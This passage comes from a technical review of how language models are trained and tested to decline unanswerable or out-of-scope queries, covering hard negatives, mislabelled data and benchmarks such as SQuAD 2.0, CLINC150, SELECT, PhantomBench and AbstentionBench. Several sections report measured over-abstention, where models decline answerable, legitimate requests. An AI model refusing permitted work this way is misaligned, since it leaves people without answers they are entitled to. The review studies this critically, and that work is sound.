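|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 37.2% | 24.6% | 72.4% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Real only | 93.6% | 95.6% | 100% | 0% | 56.2% |
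| Real and other-domain | 47.8% | 7.8% | 67.8% | 2.8% | 58.2% |
| Real and same-domain | 25.4% | 5.0% | 62.4% | 10.8% | 53.8% |
| All four kinds | 17.0% | 1.4% | 0% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Real, blank and random | 16.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 24.0% | 48.4% |

Training on random images suppressed unsupported answers as well as training on structured ones. On same-domain wrong images, random images did better by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 points better to 1.8 points worse. Ahmed and colleagues report the same conclusion for three random seeds, all on this one model. Structured images were associated with higher accuracy on real images, with 17 more correct answers in 500 questions. The model trained on random images also declined to answer on nine more of the real images, so part of its good result on wrong images may come from declining slightly more often in general.

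A language model judged which replies were unsupported. A check against human labels suggests that about 40% of the replies it flagged were acceptable, so the true rates of unsupported replies are probably lower than reported. This matters less for comparing the two versions, provided the judge errs equally often on both.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Not all of the random images were easy, because some would come from the same domain as the question. If the ten domains are equally large, about one random image in ten would do so, or about 600 in a training set with two random images for each of 3,000 questions. The share would be higher if the domains vary in size. By contrast, a random answer in the experiment by Hoche and colleagues comes from another question, so it is almost never a near miss.

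The table suggests that without those 600, the model would have performed more like the one trained on real and other-domain images. That model still answered 47.8% of the same-domain wrong images, compared with 25.4% for the model trained on real and same-domain images. So a developer may not need to select hard negatives deliberately if a random draw already includes some. The experiment does not show that far negatives are enough, which is consistent with the medical experiment.

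The designs also differ in the shortcuts they allow. Ahmed and colleagues pair each question with both right and wrong images, so the model can't decide from the wording and has to use the image, even when the wrong image is very different from the right one. An encoder trained on answers to different questions can separate them by topic without ever learning to compare facts. A same-domain image is only a moderately hard negative because it need not resemble the right image, whereas a wrong answer to the same question may differ from the right one by a single word.

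One result conflicts with the medical experiment, where detectors trained only on hard negatives did poorly on easy ones. Here, training on same-domain images made the model slightly better at declining other-domain images than training on other-domain images did. The vision-language model may have kept more of its general knowledge because fine-tuning changed only small added components, whereas the medical projector could lose any information that its training didn't reward. But training on either kind of wrong image did little to help the model decline blank images.

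### Refusals of unseen kinds

Developers can't collect examples of everything a system should decline, so they also need to know how far training it to decline some kinds of request carries over to others. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, using models that are now old, including Mistral-7B. They trained the models to perform some tasks and decline others, then tested them on kinds of request absent from training. The models were supposed to decline the other tasks because they were out of scope, even though the models could often have done them.

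In one set-up, the model was to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis, and decline mathematics and program execution. After ordinary fine-tuning, it declined 95% of new requests of the kinds it had been trained to decline, but only 28% of requests of unseen kinds. With only an instruction in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the same model declined 42% of requests of unseen kinds, so in this case fine-tuning with two kinds of negative seems to have made the model less likely to decline unseen kinds.

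When Yunis and colleagues reversed the roles and trained the model to decline the six language tasks, fine-tuning raised refusals of unseen kinds of request from 28% to 52%. The reversal also changed which tasks the model was meant to accept, so the wider range of negatives is only one possible reason for the increase. In a cleaner comparison, they added kinds of request to the refusal set while keeping it at 2,048 examples, and ordinary fine-tuning again did better with more variety.

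Circuit Breakers needed less variety in the training negatives. This method changes the model's internal representation of each request it should decline until the new representation is unrelated to the original, which disrupts the reply. In the two set-ups, it declined 79% and 96% of requests of kinds not seen in training. However, its "refusals" are often a few repeated words, so a deployed system would have to detect the broken text and replace it with something a user can understand. The method was also much harder to tune than ordinary fine-tuning.

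They also tried near-distribution negatives, asking a model to accept one summarization task and decline others. Every trained method did well when the training negatives included other summarization tasks. Without them, ordinary fine-tuning did poorly, but Circuit Breakers and a classifier on the model's internal states still did well, so the need for near-distribution negatives depends partly on the training method. When other summarization tasks were the only negatives, Circuit Breakers became very poor at declining unrelated requests, much as the medical detectors did.

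### Altering the question or the evidence

*Semantic Flip* (2026) compares two ways of making negatives for robots that answer questions from recorded video. One uses a language model to rewrite an answerable question so that the video no longer contains the answer. The other keeps the question and digitally erases the object it refers to from the video. A small classifier then learns from these examples when to decline, using the hidden states of a vision-language model that stays unchanged.

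Training on rewritten questions gave an F1 of 0.949 on 135 answerable and 135 unanswerable questions about locations on a campus, compared with 0.687 for training on altered video and 0.956 for training on both. The gap between rewritten questions and altered video remained when each had about 270 training examples (0.937 compared with 0.687), so the quantity of training data doesn't explain it.

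However, the test favours rewritten questions because its unanswerable cases are all newly written questions paired with unaltered video. About half ask for something a camera can't record, such as the temperature of a laboratory, and a classifier might recognise those from the wording. A test that kept the questions and changed the videos could easily favour the other method.

On a second test, AbstainEQA, adding altered video raised F1 from 0.703 to 0.738, which *Semantic Flip* presents as a complementary benefit. But detection error also rose slightly, from 0.316 to 0.321. The altered video mostly made the classifier decline more often. It declined 91% of the unanswerable questions, up from 75%, and 55% of the answerable ones, up from 38%. Declining every question would have scored an F1 of 0.667 on this evenly split test.

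AbstainEQA has five categories of unanswerable question, and the training negatives covered three of them. In the two categories left out, the classifier still caught 89% of the questions that asked for unavailable information and 68% of the requests beyond the robot's abilities, compared with 69% to 92% for the categories in training. This version also declined 48% of the answerable questions, which makes the 68% less impressive. Telling the question writer which categories to produce did not improve F1, which was 0.738 with a prompt that named categories and 0.746 with one that did not.

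Ahmed and colleagues' results are a stronger warning against altering only the question or only the image. They trained a model to decline unanswerable questions about valid images, with no wrong images in the training set. It then answered 77% of the blank and wrong-image inputs as though the image were valid, so learning to reject bad questions evidently did not teach it to check the image.

### Mislabelled negatives

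Hard negatives are the most likely to be mislabelled. For the hospital assistant, someone might rewrite a question about diabetes in pregnancy to ask about a patient who had diabetes before she conceived, and label it "not covered". If the guidelines do cover that case, the label is wrong and training on it teaches the detector to decline a legitimate question.

Automatic generation adds to the risk. The model that rewrote questions for *Semantic Flip* was given only the original question, not the video, so it could not check whether the new one was unanswerable. One of the researchers reviewed a random 5% of the rewritten questions for failures such as remaining answerable, and more than 92% passed. If the sample was representative, up to about 260 of the 3,303 rewritten questions were faulty.

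An automatic filter also dropped any question for which at least 70% of the distinct words in it and the original combined appeared in both. Changing one word in a 12-word question leaves 11 of 13 words shared, or 85%, so the filter would drop it. This removes near-duplicates that may still be answerable, but it would also remove most of the one-word swaps that served as hard negatives in the medical study.

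Ahmed and colleagues checked their same-domain wrong images and found only 2 in 3,000 that plausibly showed what the question was about. This seems low for a collection with many chest radiographs, where one patient's image can often be used to answer a general question about another's. The same-domain cases were harder to judge. Two annotators disagreed about whether the model's reply was acceptable in 46 of 140 cases with same-domain images, but in only 13 of 140 with blank ones.

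Engineers in information retrieval have long faced the same problem. They train search models on passages that resemble the right result but are assumed not to answer the query, and some of those passages do answer it. Common remedies are to skip the highest-ranked candidates, drop candidates that score too close to a known right answer, and use a slower, more accurate model to check the rest and relabel any that are relevant.

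The last remedy applies most directly to abstention, but the check has to match the reason for declining. If the evidence is supposed to be missing, a strong model can try to answer from the supplied documents. If the answer is supposed to be beyond the system's knowledge, developers can have the system attempt the question several times, as Yang and colleagues did. If the question is supposed to be out of scope, a correct answer doesn't show that the label is wrong, so someone has to check the operator's rules. These filters all tend to remove the hardest genuine negatives along with the mislabelled ones, because both look answerable.

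### Learning the generator's style

Even when negatives are labelled correctly, a detector can learn the writing patterns of the model that generated them, as may have happened with the term swaps in the medical experiment. *Semantic Flip* mentions an earlier finding that a simple word-frequency classifier could match a fine-tuned model on AbstainEQA, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had learned little more than the wording.

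Altered video carries a similar risk, because digital erasure leaves traces that a classifier could learn to detect. To test this, *Semantic Flip* replaces careful erasure with cruder methods, such as filling the area with grey, noise or the average colour. F1 fell from 0.738 to between 0.674 and 0.714. Because these scores were still competitive, the paper concludes that the classifier had learned to detect missing evidence.

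This doesn't follow, because every version also trained on the same rewritten questions, and training on those questions without any altered video gave an F1 of 0.703. Three of the four cruder methods scored lower, so their scores are almost no evidence of what the classifier learned from the video. A better control would erase objects that the question doesn't mention and keep the label "answerable". A classifier that relied on traces of erasure would decline those cases too.

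Another safeguard is to test on negatives made differently from those in training. Ahmed and colleagues did this with wrong images they constructed for MMStar, an outside benchmark. Their full method reduced unsupported answers from 38.0% to 5.2%, with accuracy almost unchanged.

### Over-abstention and hard positives

Training on negatives tends to make a model decline more inputs of all kinds. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the share of real images that the model declined rose from 1.6% to 22.2%. Chance strongly affected the size of this increase. Two copies of another model, InternVL3-8B, trained identically except for the random seed, declined 6.2% and 44.3% of real images.

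Part of this is a badly placed threshold, which developers can adjust after training. Ahmed and colleagues made the first word of a refusal less likely, which cut one model's refusals of real images from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers from 6.0% to 10.3%. But moving a threshold does not help the model tell difficult answerable cases from unanswerable ones. Learning that distinction requires hard positives, which are answerable queries that look as though the system should decline them.

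Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, make hard positives by adding irrelevant or weakly related passages to good evidence. For the hospital assistant, a hard positive could be a question about diabetes in pregnancy, given with the passage that answers it and several passages about diabetes in other adults. The assistant should still answer, because one of the passages contains the answer.

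They use this in a system where one part searches for evidence and another part, the generator, either answers from it or abstains. The generator earns a reward for a correct answer when the evidence is sufficient, and for abstaining when it isn't. If *s* is the probability that the evidence is sufficient and *p* the probability that the generator would then answer correctly, answering earns *sp* on average and abstaining earns 1 − *s*. It pays to answer only when

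*s* > 1/(1 + *p*).

A generator that always reads good evidence correctly should answer when *s* is above 0.5. One that reads it correctly only half the time should answer only when *s* is above 0.67. Generators that use messy evidence poorly therefore learn to abstain when given it, and so get less practice at answering from it, which hard positives provide.

The training labels in this system are rough, because retrieved evidence counts as sufficient if the text of the correct answer appears anywhere in it. A passage that mentions Paris in passing would count as sufficient for a question about the capital of France, and one that gives the right answer in different words might not.

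Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the full system averaged 47.2% exact matches with the stronger of two underlying models, compared with 45.6% for the best competing methods. Park and colleagues switched abstention off for these tests, so the result shows that the system answers better but doesn't show that it over-abstains less. A direct test would measure how often the generator declines to answer when the evidence is padded but sufficient, with and without hard positives in training.

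### Tracing abstention to training examples

Most of these experiments change a whole category of negatives at once. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, instead score individual fine-tuning examples for their effect on abstention. They use influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. They measure behaviour as the probability the model gives to abstaining replies on 300 questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise.

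One example with a helpful score is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, declined because she is fictional. One with a harmful score is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", answered with a vague comparison.

Luo and colleagues then changed the highest- or lowest-scoring 2.5% of the training data and retrained four open models. Doubling the weight of those examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Keeping the instructions but replacing the replies with abstentions reliably increased abstention on unanswerable questions, and replacing the replies with direct answers reduced it. Both effects were larger than those from making the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

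Each score applies to a single example, but the experiment changed examples in sets, so it does not show that any one example caused a model to abstain. The main measure, abstention recall, also rises when a model declines more queries of every kind, although Luo and colleagues say the changes were concentrated on relevant behaviour.

The result also bears on mislabelling, because putting an abstention after an answerable instruction deliberately creates a mislabelled negative. Doing this in 2.5% of the data was enough to shift a model's behaviour, so a small share of accidental mislabelling could also matter if it falls on influential examples. Influence scores might help reviewers decide which labels to check first, and these results suggest that correcting the reply would do more than deleting the example.

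### The experiments side by side

| Study and setting | Training examples compared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoche and colleagues: comparing sampled answers | None, random, or wrong answers to the same question | Ranking wrong answers above right ones; no queries rejected | AUROC of 0.650 with no negatives, 0.705 with random and 0.759 with hard |
| Ahmed and colleagues: questions about images | Structured or random wrong images | Same-domain wrong images; real images | Unsupported answers: 17.0% structured, 16.2% random. Accuracy on real images: 51.8% and 48.4% |
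| Yunis and colleagues: models restricted to certain tasks | Two or six kinds of request to decline, with different accepted tasks | Kinds of request absent from training | Ordinary fine-tuning declined 28% with two kinds and 52% with six |
| *Semantic Flip*: robots answering from video | Rewritten questions, altered video, or both | New unanswerable questions about unaltered video | F1 of 0.949, 0.687 and 0.956 |
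| Park and colleagues: answering from retrieved evidence | Hard positives made by padding sufficient evidence | Seven question-answering benchmarks with abstention off | Full system 47.2% exact match, best competitors 45.6%; over-abstention not measured |
| Luo and colleagues: general fine-tuning | Influential examples reweighted, deleted or given new replies | Abstention on unanswerable questions | New replies shifted abstention in the intended direction; reweighting and deletion did not do so reliably |

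## Test sets built from queries that resemble answerable ones

Testing a detector on unanswerable queries from a new source can show whether it has only learned the style of the generator that produced its training examples, but each way of making near-distribution queries leaves its own clues. The table gives an example of each of five methods.

| How the builders make the negative | Query to decline | Nearby query to answer | Reason to decline |
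|---|---|---|---|
| People write questions that a passage can't answer | "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", when the passage mentions the treaty but not its name | A question about a fact in the same passage | The evidence is missing |
| They leave a category out of the system's list | "create a contact labeled mom" | "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" | It is out of scope |
| They delete one line of evidence | A Pali sentence to translate, without the only example that contains one of its words | The same sentence with every example in place | The evidence is missing |
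| They ban one branch of a tree of topics | A question about the Nile, under a ban on rivers | A question about oceans | It is out of scope |
| They invent something | A question about the date of the "Battle for Wagner" | The same question about a real battle | No answer exists |

### Questions that people write

In a reading-comprehension test, a system has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing test of this kind to make SQuAD 2.0. Paid crowdworkers wrote questions that a paragraph could not answer. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph about a 1937 treaty, for example, also names the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which a system may wrongly pick. About half of all wrong answers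 to unanswerable questions matched the plausible answer exactly.

Rajpurkar and colleagues compared these questions with two kinds of automatically generated unanswerable question. The first kind pairs an existing question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen because it shares distinctive words with the question. The second edits the question by rule, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. They trained and tested three systems on each kind, with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in each test. F1 here measures the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one, and abstaining on an unanswerable question earns full marks.

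| Source of the unanswerable questions | F1 of the best system | Approximate lead over declining everything |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 67.6 | 18 points |
| Another paragraph | 83.0 | 33 points |
| Edits by rule | 89.6 | 40 points |

Each system had trained on the same kind of unanswerable question it faced in the test, so unfamiliarity can't explain the gap. The human-written questions were more varied than the rule-generated ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the human-written questions and found that 41 relied on an antonym or a swapped name, number or date, the only changes the rules make. Another 24 asked for something the paragraph didn't state, and 7 were answerable.

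The gap is out of date, since the systems are from 2018. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that a 2019 system built on BERT, an early pretrained language model, reached 83% on SQuAD 2.0 after training on machine-generated unanswerable questions. Such questions made an easy test in 2018, but that does not show they are useless for training.

The wording of the human-written unanswerable questions may reveal that they are unanswerable. Different people wrote the answerable questions earlier, for a dataset in which every question had an answer. Workers trying to write an unanswerable question may use words such as "never" or "unconditionally", both of which appear in the published examples. Testing a classifier that sees only the questions would show how well wording alone separates the two groups.

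Pairing an old question with a new paragraph avoids the problem if the test also includes the question with its own paragraph, because the same wording then appears under both labels. However, many of the new paragraphs are irrelevant. To address this, *AGent* (2023) paired SQuAD questions with similar passages to make 975,520 candidates, classed 89,432 of them as challenging and kept 50,404, about 5% of the candidates. Choosing difficult pairs also makes it more likely that some pairs labelled unanswerable can be answered.

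### A category left off the list

Many customer-service assistants sort each request into one of a fixed set of actions, called intents, such as transferring money or reporting a lost card. If a request fits none of them, the assistant should say so. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for this, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in ten domains, from banking to cooking, and 1,200 requests that fit none of the intents.

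The same crowdsourcing methods produced the in-scope and out-of-scope requests, so they are similar in style. Some out-of-scope requests were workers' mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but not matching any. Others came from prompts on topics the assistant doesn't cover. Only about 69% of the requests from those prompts were out of scope, so nearly a third would have been mislabeled if people who knew all the intents had not checked them.

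After training on 100 out-of-scope examples, BERT classified 96.9% of in-scope requests correctly but recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope ones. With 250 examples, it classified 96.7% of in-scope requests correctly and recognised 59.2% of out-of-scope ones. No classifier recognised more than 66% of out-of-scope requests.

These figures don't show that BERT couldn't separate the groups. Its in-scope accuracy means that it wrongly declined at most 3.1% of legitimate requests, so a hospital or bank willing to decline more of them could have caught more out-of-scope requests. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold for the confidence-based version, which had a recall of 52.3%, on a validation set where only 100 of 3,100 requests were out of scope, compared with 1,000 of 5,500 in the test set. If they scored the validation set by plain accuracy, its small share of out-of-scope requests favoured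 answering.

How closely these requests resemble answerable ones depends on the assistant's scope. "Create a contact labeled mom" is similar to sending a text, one of the 150 intents, but very different from checking a bank balance. In *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore divide unsupported requests into out-of-domain requests and in-domain ones, which fall within the assistant's subject.

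They make the in-domain requests by removing intents from the assistant's list. They hold out 27 of the 77 intents in BANKING77, a set of banking requests, and leave 50 in scope. They also build smaller tests from CLINC150's banking and credit-card domains. According to *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (2024), they hold out 5 of the 15 intents in each. If "rewards balance" were one of the five, the assistant would have to decline "how high are the rewards on my discover card", although a credit-card customer might well ask it. All of these tests reuse the original CLINC150 negatives as out-of-domain requests.

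Holding out categories gives the in-domain requests the same writers, style and subject as the legitimate ones. The out-of-domain requests in the BANKING77 version are not matched in this way because they come from another dataset, whose text Larson and colleagues had put in lower case and stripped of final punctuation. Unless the banking requests were treated the same way, a detector could separate the two sources by capital letters and question marks. High scores on out-of-domain requests may partly reflect such differences.

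A held-out category can also overlap with one that remains. A request about a card that has gone missing in the post might fit either "lost card" or "card not arrived", so after one of these intents is removed, the other may still be a correct label. Because the held-out requests fall into a limited number of categories, they cover less of what users might ask than the original CLINC150 negatives do.

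These datasets remain in use. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) tests a new detector on CLINC150, BANKING77 and a set of programming questions.

### One line of evidence removed

Deleting evidence leaves the question unchanged, so the wording can't reveal whether the question is still answerable. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, August 2026) applies this idea to 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives examples in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, 16 on average, and the solver works out the rules and translates new sentences. Majmudar and Filatova delete one example and tell the model to answer "N/A" to any question it can't solve from the remaining examples.

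They choose which example to delete using a Question Damage Score, which counts the questions whose text or official answer contains a word found only in that example. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scores above zero. For comparison, they make a version of every puzzle with an example deleted at random.

In the Pali puzzle, the example targeted for removal is *samano tathāgato hoti* ("The philosopher is enlightened"), the only one containing *hoti* ("is"). Two questions depend on that word, so both are scored as unanswerable once the example is gone.

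This label is probably wrong. One of the two questions asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, which still contains the missing word. The puzzle's vocabulary list gives the words for king, village and god. The remaining examples show that *-ti* ends a singular verb and that *-o* marks a subject but not an object. A sentence with two nouns in the subject form and no object almost certainly means "The king is the god of the village". The solver can then copy *hoti* into the answer to the other question. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.88 on this puzzle both before and after the deletion.

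Words that share a stem cause a similar problem. In Permyak, *purtnis* means "their knife" and *purtəla* means "for the sake of my knife", so a solver missing one word can recover part of it from the other. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge this, but they claim that the puzzles they label unsolvable would remain so however finely the words were divided, which the Permyak example contradicts. When they asked three models whether the original answers still held for the 46 damaged puzzles, Gemini classified 33 as unsolvable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 28 and GPT-5.4 classified 23.

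The table shows how many of the 53 puzzles each model abstained on or gave no output for.

| Model | Complete puzzle | Random deletion | Targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Claude abstained most often, but the deletions seem to have had little effect on how often it did so. It declined 13 puzzles when they were complete and 15 after targeted deletion. Of those 15, it had answered 11 when they were complete, so it must have answered 9 of the original 13 after deletion, despite having less evidence. Majmudar and Filatova ran each puzzle once, so chance may explain much of this. Their counts also don't show whether a model declined the damaged question or a sound one.

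They point to 21 puzzles on which Gemini did as well or better after a deletion it had judged fatal, and argue that reasoning from the remaining examples alone does not account for this. Part of this result has a simpler explanation. A deletion usually damages only some of a puzzle's questions, and the score won't fall if the model was already getting those wrong. Gemini scored zero every time on one of the 21 puzzles.

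The results without examples are better evidence that the models use outside knowledge. Gemini still answered 27% correctly on average, GPT-5.4 17% and Claude 15%. The collection includes Swedish, Welsh and Turkish, which these models have certainly seen in training, and UKLO has published the puzzles with their answers. A correct translation from memory violates the instruction to use only the examples, but it isn't a factual error.

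The design still improves on tests that contain no answerable questions, because each puzzle with a deleted line is paired with a complete version that is otherwise identical. Little could reveal which puzzles are labeled unanswerable, except a gap in the numbering if the builders didn't renumber the remaining examples. The weakness is in deciding which puzzles the deletion has made unanswerable.

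### One branch of a tree

An operator may want a model to avoid a whole subject, including parts that the instructions don't mention. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, built a benchmark called SELECT to measure how far such a ban extends. They took 394 concepts from YAGO, a public database that arranges concepts in a tree, and made a model refuse questions about one concept at a time.

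A model banned from discussing rivers should refuse questions about the Nile, a descendant of "rivers" in the tree. It should still answer questions about oceans, a sibling, and about water bodies in general, the parent. The topics are harmless, which keeps the new refusals separate from those the model learned in safety training.

Vasisht and colleagues tested an instruction alone, an instruction with worked examples, and activation steering, which shifts the model's activations towards refusal when a query seems related to the banned concept. They also fine-tuned models on refusals and ordinary answers, with and without further training to prefer the right kind of reply. Models refused more than 80% of queries about the banned concept itself in 16 of the 24 combinations of technique and model. At the low end, the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, refused only 25% when given just an instruction.

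The averages below cover the four open models on which they tried every technique.

| Technique | Banned concept refused | Descendants refused | Siblings and ancestors answered | Mean of the last two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 78% | 54% | 79% | 67% |
| Instruction with examples | 92% | 72% | 67% | 69% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% | 74% |
| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% | 74% |
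| Fine-tuning and preference training | 63% | 46% | 85% | 66% |

Vasisht and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning offers the best balance, because the share of descendants it refuses and the share of other topics it answers differ by only 10 points on average. But a model that refused half of all queries at random would have a difference of zero. Steering and fine-tuning are level on the mean of the two rates, though steering answers more of the neighbouring topics and fine-tuning refuses more of the descendants.

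The averages also hide some extreme cases. Given an instruction with examples, Gemma 2 2B refused 97.6% of questions about descendants but answered only 23.3% of those about siblings and ancestors, so it was refusing most questions of both kinds. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4o refused 79.6% of the questions about descendants and answered 94.6% of the others.

In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal rates under prompting and steering were 20% to 60% lower for descendants five steps below the banned concept in the tree than for those one step below. With fine-tuning, refusal rates held steady or rose. Vasisht and colleagues present this as an advantage of fine-tuning, but it may be due to the number of questions about descendants each method used. Fine-tuning used 20, along with 20 about the concept itself, while the worked examples in the prompt included two and the steering data five. They also found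 that missing knowledge of how the concepts are related could explain at most 35% of the failures, so most failures did not occur because the model lacked facts such as that the Nile is a river.

The ranking of techniques changed for combined concepts, such as the damage that nylon production does to rivers. Fine-tuned models answered only 47.7% of questions about siblings and ancestors of these concepts, and steering had the best balance. An operator therefore can't assume that a technique that works well for a ban on "rivers" will also work well for a narrower ban.

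In SELECT, the obvious clue that a question is banned is the name of the banned concept. Most questions about rivers probably contain the word "river", but questions about the Nile need not. A simple keyword filter could therefore do well on the concept and badly on its descendants. It would also correctly let through questions about oceans, which don't contain the word either. Using this filter as a baseline would show how much of a ban's spread to descendants requires any understanding of the tree.

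Labels are less certain for ancestors than for siblings, because a question about water bodies may well be about rivers. GPT-4o wrote all the questions, and Vasisht and colleagues checked 180 of them for plausibility and relevance, but a question can be relevant to its own concept and still touch on a banned one. The benchmark appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025, and all the models in it are now old.

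### Things that don't exist

The questions in *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, June 2026) have no answer because their subjects don't exist, whereas a question about a banned topic has an answer that the system should withhold. Jung and Gonen made more than 62,000 names by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with "entermolecule", a splice of "enteric" and "macromolecule". For events, they attached a rarer word to a common frame, as in "Battle for Wagner". They kept only names with no exact match in Dolma, a text collection of more than two trillion tokens.

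Questions from fixed templates then ask whether the thing exists, what it means, or when or where it happened. Six open models answered as though the thing existed in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it did, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Models therefore seem more likely to invent an answer when the question presupposes that the thing exists. Across all questions, the rate of such answers ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

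To check for over-abstention, Jung and Gonen asked the same kinds of questions about common concepts, each of which occurs at least 500 times in Dolma. Many models were clearly selective. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which were among the best at declining questions about invented concepts, also tended to decline more questions about real ones. Some of their success may therefore come from declining more in general.

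This comparison probably overstates over-abstention, because many real concepts have no date or place. A model that treats a scientific term as real but says it has no single place of discovery is counted as abstaining, even though that may be the best reply available. Jung and Gonen found that such refusals made up a larger share of abstentions on common concepts than on invented ones. Testing only questions with a known answer would separate these refusals from real over-abstention.

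A phrase can be absent from a text collection and still have a meaning. A doctor could reasonably take "levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms, to mean inflamed skin caused by the drug levamisole, but a model that explained it that way without enough caveats would count as hallucinating. Other names are easy to recognize as fake, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", whose word order is wrong. The fixed templates keep the rest of the question from revealing the label, but the name itself may still reveal it.

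Two people rated invented and rare real names for specificity and plausibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Invented entities scored 2.64 for specificity, compared with 3.62 for rare real ones. Plausibility did not differ significantly, but the ratings covered only 10 rare terms and 12 rare entities, and the raters agreed on the plausibility of terms barely more often than chance. These ratings are therefore weak evidence that invented names pass for real ones.

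### Can invented concepts stand in for rare ones?

Jung and Gonen argue that PhantomBench also shows how models behave on rare concepts, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma. This would make testing easier, because checking answers about obscure facts is slow, while any substantive answer about an invented concept is wrong by design. Their main evidence is that, across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated more strongly with those on rare concepts (0.755) than with those on common ones (0.322).

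The difference is large. If the 64 combinations were independent, the 95% ranges would be about 0.63 to 0.84 and 0.08 to 0.53. The combinations come from only eight models, so the true uncertainty is greater. In most models, the kinds of abstention (expressing doubt, suggesting a misspelling or asking for context) also looked similar for invented and rare concepts.

However, a correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal. A model could decline 80% of questions about invented concepts and 40% about rare ones, and the correlation would still be high if other models kept the same proportion. Jung and Gonen also don't report how many of the answers about rare concepts were correct. Their evidence supports using questions about invented concepts to predict which models will decline more questions about rare ones, but not to estimate how often those models will be wrong about rare concepts.

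Invented and rare diseases also call for different behaviour, because a rare disease has a correct description and a model should give it if it can. A model that declines questions about both at the same rate may be failing to distinguish them. If a developer used the invented diseases to tune such a model's abstention threshold, the resulting system could refuse questions about real illnesses.

A reply that declines to answer can still be inaccurate. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions and found false claims about related things in 11. In one published example, a model's reply expresses doubt that a "Delta Air train crash" took place, then describes a different incident, which they mark as a hallucination.

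### Who asks such questions?

Few of these queries came from people who wanted an answer. The SQuAD 2.0 workers saw the passage and were told to write questions it couldn't answer. PhantomBench uses templates and makes up names by splicing two words together. Users do misremember names, but seldom in that way. GPT-4o wrote the questions for SELECT, with five real user queries as examples for each set. The linguistic puzzles are furthest from ordinary use, although a puzzle with a missing example resembles a retrieval system with a missing passage.

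Requests in a held-out category are probably the most realistic, since a customer who doesn't know what an assistant can do will ask for unsupported services in the same words as supported ones. The question about the non-pregnant adult with diabetes is one such request. SELECT also tests scope, but its models may discuss everything except one topic, whereas the hospital assistant may discuss only one.

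Natural Questions is more realistic because its questions come from Google searches, and some are paired with pages that don't answer them. But realistic questions are harder to label. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) re-examined 450 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 350 from TyDi QA, a multilingual collection. Annotators searched the wider web for answers and sorted the questions by type. On the Natural Questions sample, they agreed on about 70% of questions at first, and on more than 90% of new questions after resolving common confusions.

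An evaluator could take questions users have asked the hospital assistant, find the guideline passages that answer them, and test each question with and without those passages. This would keep the users' real wording while controlling whether each question is answerable. Someone would still have to check that no other passage gives the answer.

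## Benchmark results for current language models

AbstentionBench tests some questions this way, with and without the information needed to answer them. Kirichenko and colleagues released it in June 2025 with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. They shortlisted 82 datasets from research on abstention and uncertainty, kept 17, and made three more from existing tests of mathematics and science. The collection covers six reasons to decline to answer. The last column of the table gives abstention recall for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

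| Reason to decline | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write "The Adventures of Tom Sawyer"? | 53% |
| Stale knowledge | What is the audience score of a series' latest season? | 95% |
| Subjective question | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 73% |
| Underspecified context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | 69% |
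| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | 82% |

Most labels are based on the question or the evidence supplied with it. The labels of stale questions also depend on when the models' training ended, and some requests, such as translating an audio file, should be refused because a text-only assistant can't carry them out. But no label depends on whether a particular model would answer correctly, so a model that refuses an answerable question that is too hard for it is counted as over-abstaining.

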